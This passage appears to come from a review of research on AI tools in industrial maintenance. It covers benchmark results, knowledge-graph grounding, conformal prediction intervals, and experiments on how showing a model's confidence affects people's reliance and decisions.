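| Method | Original questions | Simple alterations | Complex alterations |
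|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no examples | 55.4% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen, a few examples in the prompt | 54.5% | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| Best retrieval method | 73.4% | 29.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 88.0% | 43.1% | 40.8% |

Both methods beat the untrained model, and fine-tuning did best throughout. But Damarla and Zhu split the questions at random, so the test covers the same ten kinds of machine as the training, and probably many of the same faults. The 88% result shows that a small model can learn documented relations between sensors and faults, but not how well it would perform on a machine the documents don't cover.

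Wording can't explain all of the falls in the last two columns. The retrieval method scores each option by its text, so relabelling or reordering the options should make no difference, yet its accuracy fell by 44 points under the simple alterations. Damarla and Zhu's altered questions could also have extra wrong options or more than one right answer, and either would lower the scores of a method that picks one option. The untrained model did worse on the altered questions than random guessing would on the originals (about 28%), which also suggests that the altered questions were harder. Damarla and Zhu measured only accuracy, so their results can't show whether any of the methods became less confident as it got worse.

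*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses questions closer to the maintenance assistant's work. Many buildings have monitoring rules that raise an alert when, for example, a temperature stays above 80°F for two hours. The rule doesn't tell the technician whether to look for a blocked valve or a slipping belt. De Silva and colleagues created 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules that engineers had written for 16 types of equipment, together with the recommended actions. Most ask for the action that best fits the alert.

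They tested 29 language models. The best scored 73.6%, and the top three were too close together to separate statistically. They then varied the questions:

- With ten options instead of four, the best model lost 13.8 points, and some smaller models lost more than 60% of their accuracy.
- With the conditions rewritten as ordinary prose, models lost 4.2 points on average.
- With the conditions reversed, so that the original answer was no longer correct, the best model still chose that answer 63% of the time.
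- Without a short description of the equipment, the accuracy of three models fell by 8.6% to 10.2%.

The fall without equipment descriptions is evidence that context helps, but each description covers a type of equipment, such as chillers, rather than an individual machine with its own history.

The result for reversed conditions is more troubling for the use of local knowledge, because the model usually gave the familiar answer although the prompt contained the decisive fact. If a fitter typed "sealed bearing" into the maintenance assistant, it might still recommend grease. A plant should therefore not only supply missing facts but also check that the advice changes when a fact does. A simple test is to run the same case twice with one detail changed.

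Nine practitioners also answered a sample of the questions and averaged 45.0%. De Silva and colleagues conclude that the questions need specialist knowledge beyond operating experience. The official answers may instead reflect the views of the people who wrote the rules. On 12 questions no practitioner chose the official answer, while leading models chose it on 10 of them. The models may know more, or they may have learned from the published engineering guidelines behind the rules, while the practitioners answered from the equipment they had worked on. The sample was small, and only examining actual repairs could settle which answers were better.

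### Giving the model the plant's records

AssetOpsBench, another IBM benchmark, tests whether an agent can find answers in a site's own data. Its 141 tasks are based on four chillers and two air-handling units in a real data centre. The agent can look up sensor readings, failure modes and work orders. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) reports that the best model completed about 65% of the tasks when it chose its tools step by step, and about 38% when it had to plan all the steps in advance.

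Many of the failures examined were failures to use the data. Agents invented equipment numbers, made up sensor readings and miscounted events spread across several documents. An organisation can connect all its records to a tool and still get answers that don't come from those records.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tried storing the same records as a knowledge graph, a database in which each machine, sensor, event and failure mode is an item with labelled links to others. The database now counts events instead of the language model, which only writes the query and puts the result into words. On 139 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4's success rate from 65% to 82–83%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did about as well with the graph, so the gain seems to come from how the data is stored and queried rather than from a better model. Tasks that needed a forecast remained difficult, because a query can't retrieve a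 forecast that hasn't been computed.

This is good evidence that organising local records helps, though Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used their own company's database. Their more striking result of 99% deserves less weight because they reached it by writing programs for the benchmark's particular kinds of question. For 53 of the 139 questions, the answer came from knowledge built into those programs, without querying the graph.

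A further 88 tasks covered ten kinds of equipment that were missing from the graph, such as electric motors. When a search of the graph finds nothing, a language model adds the likely failure modes, labelled as model-generated. The system answered 81.8% of these tasks. The label lets an engineer distinguish a plant record from a general assumption. But the system reuses the stored assumptions for later questions, so if a screen or an exported report drops the label, the assumption will look like a record.

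This step would never run for the pump, because the parts list already has an entry for the bearing.

*IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) shows in more detail which additions improve an answer. It describes a question-answering system built from 13,241 "episodes", each covering one machine over a fixed period. The data came from rotating machinery, turbofan engines, a hydraulic test rig and automated production systems. For each episode, software computes facts such as each sensor's average and trend and, where the data allows, the hours since the last maintenance. The system also has a graph of 63 known failure modes, and software checks each answer's citations against the stored facts before anyone sees the answer.

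The results for GPT-4o-mini were:

| What the system included | Valid citations | Diagnosis matched experts' | Explanation followed from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 47% | 62% | 8% |
| With facts about the episode | 62% | 71% | 23% |
| With the failure-mode graph as well | 62% | 73% | 56% |
| With enforced citations as well | 83% | 89% | 63% |
| Full system | 89% | 94% | 72% |

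A second language model judged whether each explanation followed from the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 showed much the same pattern. Facts about the machine improved the diagnoses by nine points, and requiring the model to cite them added another 16. This requirement may have helped because it made the model use the supplied facts instead of repeating a textbook pattern.

Automatic checks can miss an answer that cites real readings but claims more than those readings support. Shyalika and colleagues therefore asked ten experts to rate 22 question-and-answer pairs without knowing which system had produced them. The experts found severe overclaims in 28% of the answers from the language model alone and 2% of those from the full system. They rated the full system 4.5 out of 5 for grounding in the data, compared with 3.0 for the model alone. Their ratings agreed fairly well.

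The difference is large, but the 22 pairs are spread over four datasets and five types of question, so there is only about one pair for each combination. The experts compared the complete system with the bare model, so their ratings don't show whether the records, the citations or the final checks did most to remove the overclaims. They also judged whether an answer went beyond the evidence supplied, so they would not have marked advice to grease the sealed bearing as an overclaim.

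The reference answers have the same limitation. Shyalika and colleagues describe them as interpretations of the supplied evidence under a "closed-world assumption", which treats anything not in the evidence as absent. That is a sensible way to mark a test, but it excludes the facts that only a fitter knows. The researchers also acknowledge that the failure-mode graph may omit the peculiarities of individual machines.

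The full system can estimate what a repair would achieve, using a risk model fitted to past episodes. The model replaces one or more of a machine's recorded values and computes

change in risk = P(failure | altered values) − P(failure | current values)

With this simulator, GPT-4o-mini predicted the direction of the change correctly 88% of the time, compared with 45% without it. However, a prediction counted as correct if it agreed with the same kind of risk model that the simulator uses. GPT-4o-mini had access to the simulator's answer, so the improvement shows that it could report that answer faithfully.

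The system bases the confidence level of its estimates on how close the risk model's probabilities are to 0 or 1. The main results don't compare these levels with outcomes, so the drop in overclaims is evidence of better grounding but not of calibration.

### Predicting how long a machine will last

Engineers have long used predictive models to estimate a machine's remaining useful life, the time until it fails or needs repair. Many test their models on C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated turbofan engines that run until they fail. Some of the engines run under one operating condition and others under six, which makes the dataset convenient for studying changes in conditions.

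A predicted failure date is of limited use to a planner who doesn't know how wrong it could be. In *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation* (2023), Javanmardi and Hüllermeier put ranges around the estimates from two kinds of model on the C-MAPSS data. This tests coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, which is the equivalent of calibration for ranges. The conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability, which can break when a plant changes how it runs its machines.

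Suppose the maintenance assistant's estimates for pumps are out by up to 10 days in either direction, with every error in that span equally likely. A range of 9 days either side then covers 90% of pumps, and only 5% fail before their range begins. The plant now starts to run the pumps at a higher load, and each one fails 5 days sooner than it otherwise would. If the assistant makes the same estimates as before, a pump may now last up to 5 days longer than estimated or fail up to 15 days sooner. Coverage becomes

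(5 + 9) / (5 + 15) = 70%

The fall from 90% to 70% in the share of pumps that fail within their predicted range understates the harm. Under the old load, half of the missed pumps outlasted their range, and the only harm was an unnecessary early repair. Under the new load, all the missed pumps fail before their range begins, so the share of all pumps that break down without warning has risen from 5% to 30%.

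If the plant records the load, engineers can compute separate ranges for each load level, provided they have enough past failures at the new one. Otherwise, the assistant can detect the change only through errors in its forecasts. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), by Gibbs and Candès, describes a method that widens the ranges after a miss and narrows them after a success. This keeps long-run coverage near its target even when conditions change. The method suits forecasts that someone can check the next day. Engineers may wait months to learn whether a pump's range was right, and if they repair the pump early, they can't observe when it would have failed.

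### Warning an operator before the tool fails

Control room operators need to know that a tool is about to fail while they still have time to take over. In *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), Marot, Donnot and colleagues describe a competition they built around this problem. Each entry was a software agent that ran a simulated electricity grid, for instance by rerouting power away from overloaded lines. The agent could also send the operator an alarm when it had low confidence in its actions.

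The scoring rule rewarded agents for operating the grid well and for sending useful alarms. If an agent lost control of the grid, it earned points for an alarm sent within a set period before the failure, and more if the alarm named the right area. Alarms used up a limited budget that represented the operator's attention. An agent that raised an alarm at every sign of trouble might have no budget left when it needed help.

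This rule suits a control room better than ECE does. ECE scores an accurate warning the same whether it arrives an hour or a minute before a blackout, and it includes no penalty for interrupting someone. A plant could score the maintenance assistant similarly by counting only the warnings that reach a fitter before he acts and subtracting a penalty for each one.

But the competition simulated the operator as a budget in a program. No person received the alarms, so the scores don't measure whether an operator would have understood the problem or prevented the failure. The simulated operator also had no knowledge that the agent lacked, so an agent could score well by recognising when the grid was difficult to run, without having to allow for a repair crew's unrecorded change to a line.

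### A maintenance agent in use

IBM's Condition Insight Agent is closer to everyday use than the other maintenance systems. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on about 1,500 machines and other assets at 14 sites. Ordinary software first summarises the work orders, meter readings, alerts and known failure modes for each asset. A language model then writes an explanation with recommendations and assigns the asset a category such as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data". A separate set of fixed rules also assigns a category, and engineers use disagreements between the two to find errors.

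A category for insufficient data is sensible, and O'Donncha and colleagues report that a "substantial portion" of assets fell into it. They treat this as a sign of caution. The evidence would be stronger if they had given the number and checked whether the agent was right more often about the remaining assets.

They also cite the number of observations the agent makes about each asset as a measure of its caution. That number barely changed with the amount of evidence. Under a simple prompt, the agent averaged 4.9 observations whether it had only work orders and basic asset details or the full set of records. A prompt with detailed rules reduced the average to about 3.2.

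The detailed prompt also raised agreement with the fixed rules from 68% to 89% when the agent had only work orders and asset details. This is useful for an organisation that wants consistent categories. But the prompt contains the same criteria as the rules, so the figure measures how well the model follows instructions. It does not measure calibration or how often an asset marked "Normal" stayed in good condition.

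Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, checked the agent's statements against the supplied records and found fewer than 1% unsupported in every version of the test. The rate was already 0.7% with the simple prompt and the smaller set of records, which left little room for improvement. These figures suggest that a language model can summarise maintenance records without inventing much. They can't show whether the records were complete, because the checking model saw only the same records.

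The category "Not Enough Data" covers only known unknowns, such as missing meter readings. The pump with the sealed bearing has years of readings and work orders, so the agent would probably put it in one of the other categories.

The agent produces a summary in 15 to 30 seconds, and practitioners estimated that gathering the same information by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes. The time saved could let a plant review many more machines. The comparison leaves out the time needed to check the summary, and O'Donncha and colleagues didn't measure whether the reviews led to better repairs.

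It is still unclear how well any of these systems would work in practice. De Silva and colleagues estimate that the correct recommendations of one model in their test would be worth between $3.13 million and $4.82 million, but no technician carried them out. Shyalika and colleagues are preparing a pilot that will record how often operators agree with their system and how often it passes cases to a person.

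Practitioners at the sites that used the Condition Insight Agent sometimes overrode its categories. O'Donncha and colleagues write that these overrides mainly reflected local knowledge or planned changes to operations. This is direct evidence that people at real sites know relevant facts that a tool lacks even with access to several kinds of record. But the researchers don't report how many overrides there were or how many proved right. To find out, a site would have to record the agent's category, the practitioner's reason for changing it and what later happened to the machine. Engineers could also use the recorded reasons to decide which facts to add to the tool's inputs.

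## Experiments on showing a tool's confidence to its users

A tool's warning is useful only if it helps the person who receives it make a better decision. To test this, researchers give people a tool's advice with and without some sign of its confidence. They measure three outcomes, which are easy to confuse because papers often call more than one of them trust. Trust in the strict sense is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as giving up one's own answer for the tool's. Decision quality is how well the final decisions turn out. A fitter may distrust the maintenance assistant but follow it anyway because he is busy. He may also follow it only when its confidence is high and still have just as many broken pumps.

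### Why better-aimed reliance may not improve decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 2020) recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw eight facts, such as age and occupation, about each of 40 people from the 1994 US census and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After each prediction, the participant could keep that answer or use the answer of a real predictive model. Some participants saw the model's answer before they chose, and others didn't. Half of each group saw the model's confidence, worded as the number of times out of 10 that it is right about similar people. Participants earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

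Participants who didn't see the model's confidence used its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw it used the answer significantly more often when the confidence was above 80%, and seemed to use it less often below 60%. Zhang and colleagues call this better trust calibration, although they measured reliance. Showing the confidence made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final answers. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model.

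The likely reason is that people and the model found the same cases hard. Participants were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so on average they would have done best by always submitting the model's answer.

A simple calculation shows when a low score is worth acting on. Suppose the tool is right with probability a and the person with probability h, and their mistakes are independent. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right when they disagree, and

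P(tool right | they disagree) = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If the tool is right 95% of the time on some group of cases and the person 80%, the tool is right in 83% of their disagreements. If both are right only 55% of the time, the tool is right in 50% of their disagreements, so the person gains nothing by keeping his own answer. But if the person is right 80% of the time on cases where the tool is right 55% of the time, the tool is right in only 23% of their disagreements, and a low confidence score is a very good reason to ignore it.

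To have that advantage, the person needs information that the tool lacks. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants such information by withholding marital status from one version of the model and telling them it was withheld. But this version was only one percentage point less accurate on test data, and having the extra fact made no significant difference to how much participants relied on the model.

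The fitter's knowledge of the bearings would be an advantage, but he can't use the assistant's score to decide when to rely on that knowledge, because the score is 90% for every pump. Zhang and colleagues' participants also became more willing to drop their own answers when scores were in that range. A fitter who recognises all the sealed bearings and trusts his own judgement gets 960 of the 1,000 pumps right. If the 90% score leads him to defer to the assistant on half of the sealed ones, he gets only 930 right.

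In a second experiment, nine people saw a chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the model's prediction, instead of a confidence score. Their reliance didn't vary with the model's confidence, and their final answers were no more accurate. Nine people are too few to rule out a benefit, but the result is a reason not to assume that an explanation can replace a warning about low confidence.

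Exaggerating a tool's confidence can help when the tool is a better judge than its user. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people made more accurate decisions when researchers presented a model as more confident than it was. That makes sense if people would otherwise give good advice too little weight. Exaggeration would be wrong when the user knows something relevant that the tool doesn't, as the fitter does about the bearing.

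### Percentages, frequencies and lists of answers

People may also fail to use a confidence score because they don't understand it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared ways of presenting one. They asked laypeople to decide whether each of 15 photographs of skin marks, three of which were melanomas, showed cancer. The participants then saw the suggestion of a real image classifier, which classified 12 of the 15 correctly, and could change their answers. One group saw no confidence score, while the others saw a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or the calibrated figure written as a frequency.

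Showing the calibrated percentage did not significantly improve people's reliance compared with showing the raw one. The frequency did help people adjust their reliance, and it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's first answer. This agrees with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who also worded confidence as a frequency. "Right about 7 in 10 pumps like this one" is therefore probably a better display than "70%", and the change is easy to make.

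The result is weaker evidence on whether calibration itself matters. Recalibration reduced the classifier's expected calibration error on 50 test images from 11 points to 6, so the raw and calibrated percentages may often have looked similar. Each participant also saw only three wrong suggestions, which makes overreliance hard to measure.

Cao and colleagues also found that people leaned towards false alarms, and that this affected when they accepted the classifier's suggestions. Whether that is a mistake depends on how bad the participants thought each kind of error would be. Someone who believes a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary visit to the doctor is right to lean that way.

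Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, raise a general objection to research on AI-assisted decisions. A bad outcome doesn't show that a choice was bad, since taking an umbrella is reasonable when rain is likely, even if the day stays dry. To conclude that people chose badly, they argue, an experiment must give participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice, including how the researchers will score the answers and how the displayed information relates to the outcome. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies, of which 39 claimed to find flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 had given participants enough information to support that claim.

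The objection applies to overreliance too. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and its user has no other information and no reason to doubt one answer more than another. The best policy is to accept every answer, so a sensible user will accept all the tool's errors. A count of accepted errors therefore doesn't show that the user could have done better.

A tool can also show its confidence by listing several possible answers instead of attaching a number to one. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell and colleagues tested lists produced by conformal prediction, which are short when the model is confident and long when it isn't. In a preregistered randomised trial, people were more accurate with these lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. The advantage therefore probably came from the varying length, since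 short lists leave few wrong answers to pick and long ones leave more of the choice to the person. The trial's main comparison was between two kinds of list, so it doesn't settle whether a list is better than a single answer with a well-worded confidence score.

A list of possible answers is useful when a tool lacks local knowledge, because the user can strike out what he knows to be impossible. But the list's length depends on the model's inputs. If the plant asks for lists that are right 90% of the time, the assistant can list "safe" alone for each of the 1,000 pumps. If the plant asks for 95%, the assistant has to list both "safe" and "will fail" for every pump, because the pumps' records are identical. The longer list contains no information about any pump, but it would lead to better decisions at this plant because it leaves them to the fitter, who can recognise the sealed bearings.

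### Doubt expressed in words

Language models can express uncertainty in ordinary sentences, which users need no training to read. Kim and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, participants were less confident in the system and agreed with it less often. Their own answers also became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

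This is one of the few experiments in which a sign of doubt changed trust, reliance and decision quality together. Because the AI was simulated, the results are evidence of how people respond to hedges, but not of whether real models hedge when their answers are likely to be wrong.

By default, models' answers show little of their uncertainty. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence scores for their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. Readers saw the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. They were also worse than the models' scores at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording to match each model's internal confidence.

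Longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The models in these experiments are now outdated, but the finding is about readers, and there is little reason to think they have changed. The maintenance assistant could write three fluent, correct paragraphs on why under-greased bearings vibrate, and leave the fitter more certain of that diagnosis for a bearing that can't be greased. A limit on length would remove some of this unwarranted confidence.

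Steyvers and colleagues measured what people believed about answers, which is closer to trust than to reliance. Better beliefs should lead to better decisions when people have other information to use, but the income experiment showed that they may not.

### Clinicians and ward managers

Most of the participants so far were laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) instead tested 28 US healthcare professionals, about 60% of them radiologists. They classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They had no help in the first round, and in the second they received diagnoses from a real model that was 81% accurate overall. The next round added the probability of each diagnosis, and the last two also marked the suspected tumour. Everyone did the rounds in the same order, with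 ten images in each.

When advice came with a confidence below 90%, the clinicians rated their trust in it 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale, and their agreement 0.19 points lower, than when it came without a probability. They also took longer over the images. Confidence of 90% or more made no significant difference to trust, agreement or time, although the paper's abstract reports that it substantially increased trust.

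Clinicians may have been more careful because the images were hard to read, rather than because the score was low. The model was probably less confident about such images, and clinicians could see for themselves that an image was blurred or ambiguous, so they might have hesitated without any score. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people who did and didn't see the score at the same levels of model confidence.

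Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence led to overreliance and made diagnoses less accurate. They report a 1.5 percentage point fall in accuracy with high confidence as statistically significant, but an 8.7 point fall with low confidence as far from significant. For the other outcomes, the estimates for high and low confidence are about equally precise, so these figures may contain an error. The figures are too unreliable to support a warning against showing high confidence scores.

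A range around a forecast is a common alternative to a confidence score, and people who plan staffing and stock often work with forecasts. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, showed a prototype to 16 practitioners at a German hospital (12 ward managers or their assistants, and four nurses). The prototype used a real model to forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. Each participant used three versions. One showed only the forecast line, another added a shaded band for the range of likely values, and the third also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out.

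The researchers asked which days needed action and, in the versions with a band, which days were the most or least uncertain. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with F1, the measure behind HiL-Bench's Ask-F1:

| Version | Days that need action | Least uncertain days for care demand | Most uncertain days for absences | Confidence in decisions (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 0.96 | – | – | 5.00 |
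| With band | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 3.94 |
| With band and past forecasts | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4.44 |

Most participants couldn't read the band. When asked to pick the most uncertain day, they often chose the day the band was highest instead of widest, even though a note explained that the width was what mattered. The band still significantly lowered their confidence in their decisions, by about one point. Their trust in the system, measured by questionnaire, didn't change significantly.

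Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad, because planners who see the forecast only as a line may be too sure of it. But their doubts should be about the uncertain days, and planners who can't tell which days those are can only doubt the whole forecast. Adding past forecasts seemed to restore some confidence, though the difference wasn't significant. Everyone also used that version last, so practice may explain any gain.

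The study can't show whether the band would lead to better or worse staffing. Participants already identified the days that needed action almost perfectly without it, and Rollwagen and colleagues constructed the bands by hand to suit the questions and didn't score any schedules. The interviews are more informative. One participant asked what they were supposed to do with the uncertainty, while another suggested planning spare staff for days when absences were hard to predict. A display could give that instruction directly, for example by marking days that need a reserve nurse.

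The same participants also accepted or declined six suggested changes to a shift plan, with and without short explanations. They liked the explanations but accepted about as many suggestions with them (4.5) as without (4.4). Eye tracking showed that explanations drew attention away from the shift plan, whose share of viewing time fell from 73% to 65%. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that people read the explanation instead of checking the plan. That would be a problem if a manager needs to check the plan to notice that a change breaks a promise to a colleague.

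### A week with a scheduling tool

Experiments that last an hour can't show what happens once people learn how often a tool is right. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) followed 51 people who drive for services such as Uber and DoorDash in four US cities for seven days, and 33 of them completed all seven. The drivers planned their own working days, using a tool that recommended which hours to work and estimated the earnings. The estimates were averages of past earnings, so the study is about how a forecast is framed and not about a modern AI system.

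The drivers saw one of four displays: an average for the week, an average for each day, a range from a bad week to a good one, or the same range with more cautious wording. That wording described what a driver following the schedule would earn on average, instead of what "you" would earn. Estimates from the researchers' statistical models were:

| Display | Trust before use (out of 5) | Trust during use (out of 5) | Reliance (0 to 1) |
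|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Daily average | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Range with cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

Drivers trusted the plain range significantly more than the weekly average before using the tool, but not afterwards. They relied on the tool significantly more when it showed daily averages or the cautiously worded range, although they trusted these displays least during use. Chen and colleagues suggest that both displays may have given drivers more realistic expectations, so that a poor day didn't put them off.

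That is plausible, but the measure of reliance is generous. Drivers counted as relying on the tool on a given day if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey. Anyone who dropped out of the study therefore counted as not relying on it. The differences are also only just significant, with p-values between 0.028 and 0.041 among six comparisons for each measure, so some could easily be due to chance. The main results don't compare drivers' earnings with each display, the outcome that would matter most to them.

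Drivers' experience seems to have affected their reliance on the tool more clearly than the display did. Reliance was about 0.2 higher after days when drivers felt they had earned at least as much as the tool estimated. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* similarly describes an experiment in which a model's stated and observed accuracy affected trust more than its confidence scores did. A maintenance assistant gives people less chance to learn from experience, because an early repair makes it hard to tell whether its advice was right.

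Three of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges said they paid more attention to the optimistic end, at least to some extent. One of these three lost trust in the tool because he found the pessimistic end too low to believe. Chen and colleagues had based that end on the worst tenth of past earnings, but he and another driver found it hard to imagine anyone earning so little.

### A chatbot or a dashboard

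When a tool gives no sign of its confidence, users may look for other ways to judge an answer. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people, mostly computer science students, four tasks with invented factory data. One task was to decide which cutting machine would save the most money if it switched itself off when idle. Each participant did two tasks with a dashboard of charts and tables and two with a chatbot based on OpenAI's now outdated GPT-4o.

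The chatbot was significantly faster on two of the four tasks and led to better decisions on one, the question about idle machines. The other results are unclear because only ten people did each task with each interface. Twelve participants rated the chatbot more useful, and two rated the dashboard more useful. But when asked which they would use if they needed to be confident, 18 chose the dashboard, two chose both and nobody chose the chatbot alone.

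Participants said they wanted to see the figures behind an answer. Some repeated a question to the chatbot to see whether the answer changed. Both are reasonable ways to catch an invented number, and a plant that installs a chatbot should probably keep the dashboard beside it. But the chatbot and the dashboard draw on the same records, so a fitter who checks the advice about the sealed bearing against the parts list will find that they agree, and may be more confident as a result. Figliè and colleagues asked about preferences, so their results also don't show how many people would open the dashboard on a busy shift.

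### When a display improves decisions

The best evidence that a display can make decisions more accurate comes from the experiments on first-person hedges and on sets of varying length. Neither experiment tested practitioners at work. The three hospital and driver studies are closer to ordinary operations, but none showed that a display led to better decisions, and two didn't measure the results of people's decisions in a way that could have shown it.

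A plant can estimate the likely gain before it builds anything. If fitters would otherwise follow the tool, a warning on low-confidence cases changes accuracy by about

gain = w × u × (h − a)

Here w is the share of cases that carry a warning, and u is the share of those in which the fitter notices the warning, understands it and uses his own judgement. h and a are still the accuracy of the fitter and the tool, but only on cases with a warning. Suppose the tool puts a warning on 20% of its advice and is right in 60% of those cases. If fitters are right in 75% of them and act on half of the warnings, overall accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points. If fitters are right in only 55%, it falls by half a point.

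A better display can only raise u. Showing frequencies or stating doubt plainly in the first person may do that, but the shaded bands in the hospital study apparently left u low. Engineers can estimate h from the same records they would need for a deferral rule. If h is no higher than a, the plant should use a low score to trigger an inspection or a further measurement, because the fitter's opinion adds nothing in those cases.

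For the pumps with sealed bearings, h − a is very large, because the fitter is right about 80% of them and the assistant is right about 20%. But w is zero, because the assistant gives no warning about any of them.

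## Experiments in which the user knows something the tool does not

A fitter who remembers that a bearing is sealed can correct the assistant's advice without a warning, provided that he combines what he knows with the assistant's estimate correctly. Researchers test whether people do this by giving them a fact that the model lacks, known as private information, and comparing their decisions with those of the model or of people without the fact.

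### Adjusting an estimate for a private fact

The right method is to start from the tool's estimate and shift it by as much as the private fact implies. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is easiest to do with odds:

new odds of "safe" = tool's odds × P(fact | safe) / P(fact | fails)

The assistant gives every pump a 90% chance of staying safe, which is odds of 9 to 1. Of the 900 pumps that stay safe, 20 have sealed bearings, compared with 80 of the 100 that fail. Dividing 20/900 by 80/100 gives 1/36. Multiplying the original odds by 1/36 gives a pump with a sealed bearing odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance of staying safe. The same calculation for a pump with its original bearing gives odds of 44 to 1, or a 98% chance.

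Both probabilities have to describe pumps for which the assistant has the same data. If sealed bearings also made pumps louder, the assistant's score would already reflect some of the danger, and a fitter who applied the full correction would count that part twice. The fitter therefore needs to know what data the assistant uses.

### Why averaging goes wrong

People often take a simpler route and settle somewhere between their own estimate and the tool's. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naïve advice weighting:

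final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × tool's estimate

The mistake is to use the same weight w whether or not the person knows anything useful about the case. Suppose the assistant predicts that every pump will run for 30 days before it needs repair. Pumps with original bearings last 32 days, and those with sealed bearings last 12. The fitter estimates well for the sealed bearings but, without the sensor data, overestimates how long the other pumps will last.

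| Bearing | Actual days | Assistant | Fitter alone | Average of the two | Assistant's estimate, adjusted for the bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 30 | 44 | 37 | 32 |
| Sealed | 12 | 30 | 12 | 21 | 12 |

Averaging makes the fitter rely on the assistant too much for sealed bearings and too little for original ones. No single weight would fix both errors, because his own estimate should get all the weight for sealed bearings but only one-seventh for original ones.

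Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for this habit in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In another experiment, telling people which features the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even though its workings stayed hidden. Balakrishnan and colleagues then discouraged averaging and had people use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced the error by 34%.

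These are large gains from simple changes. A plant could try something similar by changing the question on the screen. It could ask the fitter what information he has that the assistant lacks, and how many days that adds to or takes off the pump's expected life, instead of asking how long he thinks the pump will last. However, demand for a product is easier to adjust in this way than a diagnosis, and the participants weren't planners working with their own products.

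### Telling people what the model cannot see

Some people correct for what a tool doesn't know without being told how. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (2022), Hemmer and colleagues asked people to predict house prices with help from a model. Only the participants could see photographs of the houses. They used these to correct the model's predictions, and together they did better than either people or the model alone. Photographs are a good stand-in for much local knowledge because people can often tell from one that a house is shabby without being able to list the reasons.

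*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reminders help. The researchers asked 664 people in the US to predict the sale prices of 24 houses. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a model's prediction. The researchers had withheld three of those facts from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. Participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses but not after the last 12, which the researchers used for the main results.

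One group received no information about which facts the model lacked. A second group saw a notice at the start that listed the three missing facts. A third group saw the notice and then a reminder beside every house, with the missing facts highlighted.

The constant reminders changed how people reached their predictions, especially the 172 of 664 participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale. Without reminders, many of them seem to have set the model aside and worked from the facts themselves. With reminders, a combination of the model's prediction and the three facts it lacked explained their answers much better. One participant described almost exactly the right method, saying they "assumed the model is taking an average stance" on the missing facts and then moved the price up or down.

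The reminders didn't significantly improve accuracy, though. Compared with the model's predictions, participants' predictions were closer to the true price by the following averages:

| Group | Improvement on the model |
|---|---|
| No notice | $17,466 |
| Notice at the start | $15,560 |
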